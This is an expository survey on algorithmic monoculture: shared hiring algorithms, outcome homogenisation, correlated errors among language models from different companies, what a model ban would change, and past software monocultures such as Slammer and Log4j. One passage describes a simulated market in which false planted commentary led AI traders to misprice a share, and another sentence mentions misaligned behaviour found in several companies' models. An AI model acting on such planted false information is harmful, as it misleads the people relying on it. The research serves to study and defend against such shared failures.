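In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Neither firm can see how good the candidates are, so each uses either a private ranking made by its own recruiters or an algorithm that a vendor sells to both. All the rankings contain errors. The errors in the two private rankings are independent, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list with the same errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

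Suppose there are three candidates, one strong and two ordinary. A private ranking puts the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm is more accurate, with rates of 65%, 20% and 15%.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the strong candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which is 85% of the time. If both use private rankings, the firm that hires first picks the strong candidate 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases it hires an ordinary candidate, and the second firm uses its own ranking to choose between the remaining two. That ranking puts the strong candidate ahead 70% of the time. This is the 60% of cases in which it ranks them first, plus half of the 20% in which it ranks them second, because half the time the first firm has already hired the person ranked above them. One of the firms therefore hires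 the strong candidate in 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of cases.

The firms together do better with the less accurate rankings because the second firm takes a fresh look. When the algorithm has misled the first firm, the second firm has only a 57% chance of hiring the strong candidate from the same list. Yet neither firm gains by giving the algorithm up, as its own chances of hiring the strong candidate show:

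| This firm uses | Rival uses a private ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Private ranking | 44% | 42.25% |
| Algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance instead of 44%, even though nothing has malfunctioned and no shock has occurred.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if two conditions hold, then however accurate the private rankings are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. A firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet these conditions and others don't, and in one common model sharing a ranking makes no difference.

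The calculated losses are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired was about 4% lower. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average quality of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good enough algorithm also removes the problem. If the algorithm in the example ranked the strong candidate first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, firms sharing it would hire that person 90% of the time, compared with 88% using private rankings.

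### People whom every system fails

Sharing a model may also harm the people it is used to evaluate. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, another may still hire them, but if every employer uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call this systemic exclusion. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) recounts their argument that it is unfair to the people it affects even if the model is accurate overall.

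Jain and colleagues extend the objection to how a society distributes opportunities. They describe an imaginary society in which warriors get everything worth having and a single test at age sixteen selects the warriors. Even if every child gets the same training for the test, someone who would have made a fine scribe has no route to success, and the test's flaws shape whole lives. They therefore want several kinds of opportunity and several ways of assessing people, not just one fair test.

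Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, made the exclusion claim measurable. They define outcome homogenisation as the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision maker they deal with. To calculate it, they divide the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, 0.1% of people would be failed by all three. If the observed share is 2%, the ratio is 20.

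They then tested whether sharing components raises this ratio. Using US census data, they trained models to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained one set of models on the same people's records, and another set on separate samples of the same size. Sharing records generally made the models more likely to fail the same individuals, but barely changed their error rates. A company that checked only its own model's accuracy would not have noticed the problem. An audit by racial group would also not have revealed most of the effect, because the ratio for groups stayed close to 1.

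Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. Classifiers built on the image model CLIP failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch on a set of celebrity photos. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the photo collection. Classifiers with the same base model shared more failures when the researchers trained only a final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

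Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured the problem in real products, the nine commercial systems described earlier. They compared three competing systems on each of 11 datasets. Four of the datasets give an idea of the results:

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Best system's errors that both others share |
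|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAF-DB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 54% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 59% |
| Sentiment in text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 59% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 53% |

The ratio of observed to expected joint failures runs from 4 for the faces to about 260 for the last row. Much of that difference comes from accuracy, because with error rates as high as those for the faces, the ratio could not exceed 7.5 even if the systems' failures overlapped as much as possible. The last column is easier to interpret and shows that in more than half of the best system's failures on each of these datasets, switching to either competitor would not have helped. Across all 11 datasets, that share ranges from about 13% to 67%.

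When one system improved, 27% of the errors it could have fixed were cases that both competitors also got wrong, but such cases made up only 10% of the errors it did fix. When Amazon's sentiment system improved between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 errors that all three systems had shared and introduced 78 new ones.

Some cases are harder than others, which Eckhardt and Lee had identified as a cause of joint failure in ordinary software. Toups and colleagues found that the systems were more likely to all misread a face when human labellers disagreed about its expression. But the systems also all misread some faces that the labellers found easy. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. Shared training data or components may account for the rest, but the companies disclose too little to test this.

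These systems were competitors, so the figures measure how often people had no working option even without a monoculture. If everyone moved to the most accurate of the three face systems, the average error rate would fall from 33.8% to 28.3%, but the share of faces that no system in use could read would nearly double, from 15.2% to 28.3%.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real hiring decisions using the first dataset that follows the same applicants through several employers' algorithms. It finds that applicants would need to send 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere they apply to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds, in simulations, somewhat more exclusion when all firms screen with one company's models than when they choose models at random.

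### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a rejection by an algorithm matters mainly if it leaves someone without a job, and that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left out however the firms choose. An applicant rejected by one firm also won't necessarily be rejected by the others. Once one firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the same list for the next firm.

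If the number of jobs is fixed, firms that use different algorithms would have to raise the score they require, so they wouldn't hire more people overall. The exclusion argument seems convincing partly because it is easy to imagine that the required score stays the same and every firm hires anyone who reaches it. Independent algorithms would then get more people hired, since each applicant has several chances to reach the score, but firms would have to create more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan allow a small exception when firms all pursue the same few candidates, because some searches may then fail and leave jobs empty.

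A shared algorithm could still exclude different people, perhaps all from one ethnic group. A single algorithm seems far more likely to be biased against a group than all 90 independent ones. However, people can miss out under independent algorithms without being at the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second will get no job if each firm has a different favourite. If nothing is known about the algorithms' biases, a group is equally likely to be shut out under either system. Sharing an algorithm is more dangerous if every available one is known to put some group at the bottom, and safer if none does.

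Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether the same people would be left out year after year. A reasonable algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking would change. Firms that use different algorithms could still leave out the same person every year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms again hire A and C, and B is still unemployed.

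One shared algorithm is also easier to audit for discrimination, because with several algorithms the result can depend on which firm hires first. For example, if Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B, whichever firm hires first takes A. The other firm then hires its second choice, which is B for Firm 1 and C for Firm 2.

An audit also requires someone who can see all the decisions. A vendor that serves every employer can see them, but employers with separate systems generally can't see each other's rejections.

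### Who gains and who loses

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) analyzes a market in which many firms compete for many applicants, who have their own preferences. Every firm wants the best applicants but sees only a noisy score for each. The scores are either the same at all firms or independent across firms, and the number of jobs is fixed.

When firms score applicants independently, an applicant gets a job if their highest score passes the hiring mark. One firm may easily overrate a weak applicant, but across many firms, a strong applicant's highest score nearly always beats a weak applicant's. As the number of firms grows, they hire almost only the best applicants, even though they share no information. When all firms use the same score, adding firms doesn't average out the errors, so some strong applicants lose their places to weaker ones.

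Successful applicants, however, do better under the shared score. If one firm wants them, all firms do, so they can take the job they like most. On average, applicants therefore get jobs they like better, while firms get weaker staff. Strong applicants face a trade-off between a better chance of their favourite job and a higher risk of no job.

A shared score also removes the advantage of applying widely, because every firm gives the same answer. In US college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school, so independent assessment tends to reward people who can afford more applications. In the real hiring data, extra applications helped, but less than they would have if firms had decided independently.

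### One algorithm built from many

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about firms' loss of information most seriously, but they give three reasons why the loss may be smaller than these models suggest. First, recruiters and algorithms already make some of the same mistakes, so real diversity brings less benefit than full independence would. Second, firms can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Third, according to later theoretical work they describe, if firms are free to choose their tools, the total quality of their hires is at least half of the best achievable and can be much closer to it.

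Their third reason is that everyone could use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many algorithms' assessments. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared an ordinary shared score, independent scores and a shared average of those independent scores. The average led to the best hires, the independent scores were a close second, and the ordinary shared score was further behind. The average uses all the available information, whereas a firm's own score uses only a small part of it.

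Another advantage of using several algorithms is that firms try out more people. If a platform always recommends the candidates with the best records, firms may never discover that someone it underrated is excellent. In simulations of repeated hiring, firms that started with different information made better hires over time than firms that all started with the same information. But firms did better still when they pooled their different information at the start, and they learned about as much about who the best workers were as they did without pooling.

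Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that an ensemble may be impractical because someone still has to pay for all the separate assessments. An ensemble also needs several models, so it loses information if a policy shock removes some of them. Its users would also share whatever errors remain, like lenders who all average the same two credit scores.

### When there is no fixed number of places

The reply to the exclusion argument depends on jobs being scarce, so that if a model wrongly rejects one applicant, someone else gets the job. Hedden and Raghavan accept that without this constraint, a shared algorithm can exclude more people. Their example is film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

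They argue that lending resembles hiring, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This is plausible in the short run. But a bank that finds too few acceptable borrowers can invest its money elsewhere, so wrongly refusing one applicant doesn't necessarily make room for another. If banks lend to everyone above a fixed credit score, the exclusion argument holds again.

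Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of people who would repay. If they share a model, 10% of these people can't borrow from any of the five. If their errors are independent, only one in 100,000 gets five refusals. Independent errors also help people who won't repay. If each lender wrongly approves 10% of them, 10% can borrow under a shared model, but 41% can find at least one willing lender under five independent models. Independent models therefore protect good borrowers but lead to more bad loans. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

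Benefit claims are a clearer case because, if the law entitles everyone who meets certain conditions to a payment, wrongly refusing one claimant does not free a place for another. But a claimant can usually apply to only one agency, so a different model at an agency elsewhere doesn't help. The harm to the claimant depends on whether the appeal relies on the model that made the first decision, and whether that model also decides the person's other claims, such as those for housing and disability support.

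Platforms don't have a fixed number of posts to publish, so one that wrongly deletes a post does not have to publish another in its place. If all platforms use the same moderation model, a lawful post that it misjudges can disappear from all of them. But platforms may want to be consistent about truly dangerous material, because independent filters give it more chances to get through somewhere.

In medicine, a second opinion is useful only if it can correct the first. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models', so replacing a model with a person doesn't guarantee a more independent opinion. But the models' shared failures varied with skin tone in a way the dermatologists' did not. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often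 than independent errors would predict on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest.

### Making models fail on different people

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The simplest method is to train each model on a separate part of the data. If each of five models trained this way has a 5% chance of being wrong about someone, the chance that all five are wrong about that person is about one in three million. But each part must be as large as the dataset an ordinary model needs, so five models require five times the data.

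The alternative is to train all the models on the same data with different random seeds, the arbitrary starting choices that affect how training turns out. This works only if the errors come from the seeds and not from the data. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a "replicable" training method: if the seed stays the same and the dataset changes, the prediction for any given person changes with a probability of at most ρ (here a measure of instability, not the error correlation). If one model is wrong about a person with probability q, below one half, then the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

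(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This guarantee holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and five models, the limit is about 0.03% for at least 90% of datasets. That is much lower than 5%, but the guarantee is much weaker than the one separate data provide.

Replicable training also requires much more data. The amount grows roughly with 1/ρ², so a ρ of 1% requires thousands of times the usual amount, ignoring constant factors. Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting a larger dataset is better unless a developer needs replicability for another reason.

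No training method can recover information that the data lack. If a small group of well-qualified people is missing from the dataset, all the models may reject its members. In the worst case, each tenfold reduction in the chance of such a joint failure requires the same amount of additional data. A blind spot in a shared base model creates a similar limit, because repeating only the fine-tuning generally won't remove it, however many versions a developer makes. These results are theorems about yes-or-no decisions, and nobody has yet shown how well the method works in a real hiring or lending system.

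### Free choice and forced moves

In most of this research, firms choose to share a model, usually because it is more accurate. A policy shock can push them onto the same model without that benefit. Suppose a ban leaves both firms in the hiring example with a shared algorithm that is only as accurate as their private rankings. They would then hire the strong candidate 80% of the time, compared with 88% if they used the private rankings. Either firm could raise its own chance of hiring that candidate from 40% to 44% by going back to its recruiters. But it may have dismissed them, and an agency with only one approved model may have no permitted alternative.

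Compulsion therefore weakens the argument that markets limit the damage, because that argument assumes firms are free to look for information their competitors lack. The point about fixed numbers still holds: a ban that moves every employer onto one model may change who gets a job, but it won't by itself increase unemployment. Where the number of places isn't fixed, losing a model may increase the number of people whom every remaining model fails, but can't reduce it as long as those models stay the same.

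The theory also mostly compares one shared model with fully independent ones, whereas a ban might reduce five partly similar models to three. It assumes that firms know how accurate their options are, which they may not after switching in a hurry. Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of real shifts towards or away from monoculture. Researchers could study the exclusions and suspensions of 2026 for this purpose, but only if organisations kept records of their old models' decisions.

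## Whether models from different companies make the same mistakes

If models from different companies all get the same cases wrong, a ban that cuts the number in use from five to three removes little diversity. Most studies since 2025 have found that different companies' models fail together much more often than they would by chance. How much more depends on the task and on how researchers measure it.

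### Measuring shared mistakes

One method is to count how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* applies it to two public leaderboards. On HELM, run by Stanford University, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which covered 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time. Most questions there had ten options, and random choices would have matched 13% of the time.

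It is hard to say which leaderboard's models are more alike, because the answer depends on how agreement is compared with chance. Agreement was 1.8 times the chance rate on HELM and 3.3 times on Hugging Face. But the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible, was higher on HELM, at 0.40 against 0.34. Summaries such as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* give the 60% agreement figure without the chance rate, which makes the agreement look more striking than it is.

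A measure of similarity also has to allow for accuracy, since two very good models mostly agree by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing correction for this. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. At 50% accuracy, the results of independent models match only half the time. The correction compares the observed rate of matching with this expected rate:

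κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two 90% models match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For equally accurate models, κ equals the error correlation ρ. Goel and colleagues refine κ by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and by using the probability each model assigns to every option. A model that gives two options 51% and 49% then counts as almost the same as one that gives them 49% and 51%, even though their top answers differ.

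Whether two different wrong answers should count as a shared failure depends on the harm. If two models misdiagnose a patient in different ways, both mistakes harm the patient. But a doctor who compares the two answers will notice a problem only if they differ.

Models also fail together because some questions are hard or include a tempting wrong option. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. To allow for tempting options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often a pair's wrong answers to each question would coincide, and counted only the agreement beyond that. This correction helps explain why two models resemble each other, but it is wrong for estimating harm, because a case that every model gets wrong harms all of their users at once, whatever the reason.

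### Better models have more similar errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also compares the effects of a shared company and higher accuracy. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often. On Hugging Face, the effects were closer in size, at about 7 points for a shared company, 8 for a shared architecture and 5 for accuracy.

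Using models from two different companies sometimes gave no more protection against errors than using one model. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

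More recent models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. After adding three Gemini models, the researchers found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Adding a model from another company therefore gave no more independence than adding a second Gemini model.

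When models' errors are correlated, N models are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, the reciprocal of the bracketed term in the variance formula. The six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. But the small models were right 66% of the time, and a majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Stronger open-weight models, which users would be more likely to choose after a ban, may not be as independent.

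Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity. If 3% of the "correct" choices in such a test are wrong, and models otherwise make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, each model appears to be right about 92% of the time. The models' errors also appear to have a correlation of 0.33, because accurate models are marked wrong on the same mislabelled pairs. For models that are wrong a third of the time, the same faulty key adds only about 0.015 to the correlation. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty labels and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they used the weak models, for which little change is expected.

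The adjustment for difficulty has a similar weakness. It left the correlation among leading models at 0.47, but it measured difficulty by how the small models performed. The small models' errors had almost nothing in common with the leading models' errors, so the adjustment could hardly have made a difference.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a better measure of difficulty, which was how much the 100 people who answered each question disagreed. Nine models from seven families answered the same 1,000 questions about how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the nine was right 72%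 of the time, 22 points below what independent models would achieve. Difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of this shortfall. In about half of the unanimous errors, the models saw a contradiction where most people saw none, which looks more like a shared bias than an effect of hard questions.

The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives every sensible forecaster a large error. For example, two people who both give each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake.

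### Open-ended answers and computer code

Averages over pairs of models can hide how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models fail on two cases each, and every pair shares one failure. All three pairs may share the same case, so every model fails on it. Or each pair may share a different case, so at least one model is always right. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both situations.

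*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same question. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations between models predicted. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8%. In further tests, every model failed on 7.9% of coding tasks and on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions that offered no answer options. Multiple-choice tests tend to hide such failures, because with enough models at least one is likely to guess correctly.

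Changing models helps somewhat when the answer is a number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family did not make measurably more similar errors than other models did.

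Stronger models share fewer failures when writing code, although they share more on multiple-choice tests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from a single model. The failures of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped a third as strongly as those of two much weaker models. Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that most programs solved or most failed, which made shared failures caused by a problem's difficulty less likely.

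*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-launch experiment with AI instead of students writing the programs. It used five coding agents (programs that let a model write and test code by itself), 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

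Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same tests. But OpenAI's Codex produced 11 programs that passed the entry test, and none of them failed afterward. In this experiment, a ban on Codex would have removed the only agent free of the common faults, while a ban on one of the others might have barely reduced diversity. The effect of a ban can therefore depend more on which provider it removes than on how many are left.

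Other studies sort agents' failures by type and reach different conclusions. *SWE-Compass* (2025) found that misread requirements and incomplete solutions account for more than 60% of failures in every model. *SWE-EVO* (2025) found that GPT-5 mostly fails to follow instructions, while several open-weight models understand the task but write incorrect code. These comparisons don't show whether the agents fail on the same tasks.

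### Similar traders in a simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* claims that adding providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. Seven models each traded a share in 64 scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that could be explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value, then calculated the correlation of what was left for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, while sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

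The sample is too small to show that providers don't matter. It included at most two models from any company, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, and a sizable effect could have gone unnoticed. Each model also appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the pairs. The remaining part of the trading includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' views as well as errors, so capable models may behave alike partly because they read the same information correctly.

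The researchers also simulated a market for a single share, in which AI models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. This effect reversed when the models received eight comments in every round that falsely described the displayed value as 25 to 30% too high and told them to trade on a lower one. With these comments, the average pricing error in a market of only AI models was five to seven times that in a market of only random traders.

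Each of these markets used a single AI model, so the experiment did not test whether a mix of companies' models would have limited the damage. The random traders never read the commentary, so the comparison with them doesn't show whether human investors would have resisted it. Real investors use many sources and trade many assets, and some would profit by betting against an obvious mistake. The risk is still plausible outside the simulation. Having more providers won't help if models from every company treat the same false report as true.

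### Why models fail alike, and what a ban would change

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training data as one cause of shared mistakes. Every model can learn a falsehood that is common on the public internet. In that case, a ban changes little because the remaining models have learned the same falsehood, and a new supplier adds diversity only if it uses different data.

Another possible cause is that companies tune their models in similar ways, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. The evidence on this is mixed. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity among models tuned to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues tuned three small models with a common reinforcement-learning method, the correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. If tuning is the main cause, a ban removes little diversity as long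 as the remaining companies use the same methods, but new suppliers could add diversity fairly cheaply by tuning an existing base model differently.

Distillation would produce clusters of similar models, with each cluster sharing a teacher. Banning the teacher would not remove its mistakes from student models already in use. Banning one model in a cluster can even increase diversity, as in the earlier example of two near-identical models, whereas banning the only model outside the cluster reduces it. Distillation could explain the near-identical pair on HELM, though nobody has established how those two models are related.

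Hard or ambiguous tasks cause shared failures even among models that have nothing else in common. A ban adds to these failures only if it removes the one model that can do some of these tasks. More capable models would reduce these failures much more than additional providers of equal ability would.

Finally, if faulty answer keys account for much of the measured similarity, models are more independent than they appear, and a ban removes more diversity than the published correlations suggest. No study has yet separated all these causes, and several probably operate together.

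### Five providers or three

These findings are the main objection to the premise that users fail together more often when fewer models are in use. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between companies. At that correlation, five equally used models are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and three are equivalent to 1.6. Going from five to three therefore raises the variance by 14%, compared with 67% if the models were independent. The objection is much weaker when a ban leaves only one model, because going from two to one raises the variance by 41%.

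Choosing a second model from a different family usually lowers the correlation (ρ) between the two models' errors, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open-weight models judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the models' judgements were read another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Models that are wrong this often share many errors by coincidence, so the second model's accuracy matters as much as its independence. If two models each fail on 1% of cases, nearly all their joint failures come from the correlation, and the same reduction in ρ would cut joint failures by 27%.

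Users can also choose models for their differences. Tieman and Markou built groups of five models whose answers to unrelated questions differed most in structure. These groups, answering by majority vote, gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Gradient Institute recommends addressing errors common to all models with checks that do not rely on similar AI, such as human review and fixed rules.

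However, these studies test working models on the same questions, and many serious failures are of a different kind. Ron and colleagues, for example, state that their experiment does not cover network outages. Each company runs its own service, releases its own updates and trains its own models, so an outage, a faulty update or a training defect at one company normally doesn't affect the others. For failures like these, ρ should be close to zero, and going from five providers to three raises the variance by the full 67%. If half of each model's variance came from such failures and half from errors with a correlation of 0.42, the increase would be 29%.

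This reply relies on how the companies operate, because the studies measured wrong answers, not outages or faulty updates. The companies are also not fully separate, since they may share a data centre or pass on defects through distillation. Some security holes are specific to one provider's software, while others may come from weaknesses that many models learned from similar data. Researchers have found misaligned behaviour in several companies' models, and it could be specific to one provider or widely shared. The table lists the other flaws, starting with those that usually affect only one company.

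| Flaw | Who shares it | What changes when five providers become three |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of a provider's own service | Customers of that service | Each outage affects more users |
| Faulty update | Users of the updated model, but not those running older downloaded copies | Each faulty update affects more users |
| Defect from one company's training | Users of that base model and of models derived or distilled from it | Each defect affects more users, especially if the remaining models share a lineage |
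| Failure of a cloud host | Users of every model that runs there, whichever company made it | More users are affected if the remaining providers rely on the same host |
| Security hole | Users of one provider, or of many if their models have the same weakness | A large change for holes specific to one provider, a small one for common weaknesses |
| Falsehood common in public training data | Users of most models | Little |
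| False information in what the models read | Users of every model that reads and believes it | Little |
| Hard or ambiguous task | Users of nearly all models, and often people working without AI | Little, unless the ban removes the one model that can do the task |

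## What happened when most computers ran the same software

Ordinary software has already failed in many of the ways people fear shared AI models could fail. For the largest incidents, we know roughly who was harmed, who escaped, and whether they escaped because they used a different product.

### The 2003 warning about Microsoft

The best-known warning was *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), in which seven security experts argued that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to whole countries. Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to US consumers in 2002.

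An attack on computers can threaten a society in two ways, according to their paper. It can hit a unique and indispensable machine, such as one that controls flights at an airport, or it can cascade, with each infected computer infecting others. A country can protect indispensable machines by concentrating experts and money on them. A cascade spreads most easily when nearly every machine has the same flaws. Spare machines protect well against random breakdowns but not against a cascade, because they share those flaws.

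Geer and colleagues also accused Microsoft of tying its products together so tightly that customers could not leave, which made the software more complex and less secure. They estimated that its operating systems had four to six times as much code as competitors' systems. Using the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, they concluded that Microsoft's products should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws, but they did not count actual flaws. This complaint about complexity is separate from the one about monoculture, because if several equally faulty products had shared the market, failures would have been less correlated but no rarer.

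The paper's boldest proposal was that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry. It also proposed that Microsoft publish its interfaces and release Office for rival systems, and that users harmed by security flaws be able to sue. Its authors saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies. They thought the 50% limit would "moot monoculture risk", but two systems with half the market each would satisfy it, with an effective number of only 2. Schneier, one of the seven authors, wrote in 2010 that two is little better than one.

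Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft. He blamed the paper, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*. @stake's explanation, according to the digital rights group EDRi, was that he had released the paper without its approval.

### A worm, a library, an update and a cloud

Geer and colleagues had a recent example in Slammer, a worm that began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its spread from traffic that reached monitored parts of the internet. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. The worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's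 cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre in Washington state lost its data-entry terminals. Many networks began blocking the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

Computers that ran a different database avoided infection, but some still lost internet access because infected machines at the same site sent out copies of the worm so fast that they filled the shared connection.

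Dividing the market among several products would also have reduced the worm's reach, but would not have slowed it enough for most administrators to react before it finished. Slammer picked addresses at random, so the time it needed was roughly inversely proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues estimate that a worm able to infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect 20,000 in under an hour. If four products had shared SQL Server's customers equally, a worm that exploited one of them would have reached a quarter as many machines, or just under 20,000.

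Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events, was harder to avoid because it sits inside other products. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw, Log4Shell, that let attackers take over a machine by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, found that developers had built the library into thousands of software packages and that nobody had a full list of them. A firm that bought from several vendors could therefore have the flaw in every product without knowing it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about 16 years of work for one person.

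Attackers exploited Log4j less than many experts had predicted, and the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure by July 2022. This evidence is limited because many organisations don't record such attacks. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

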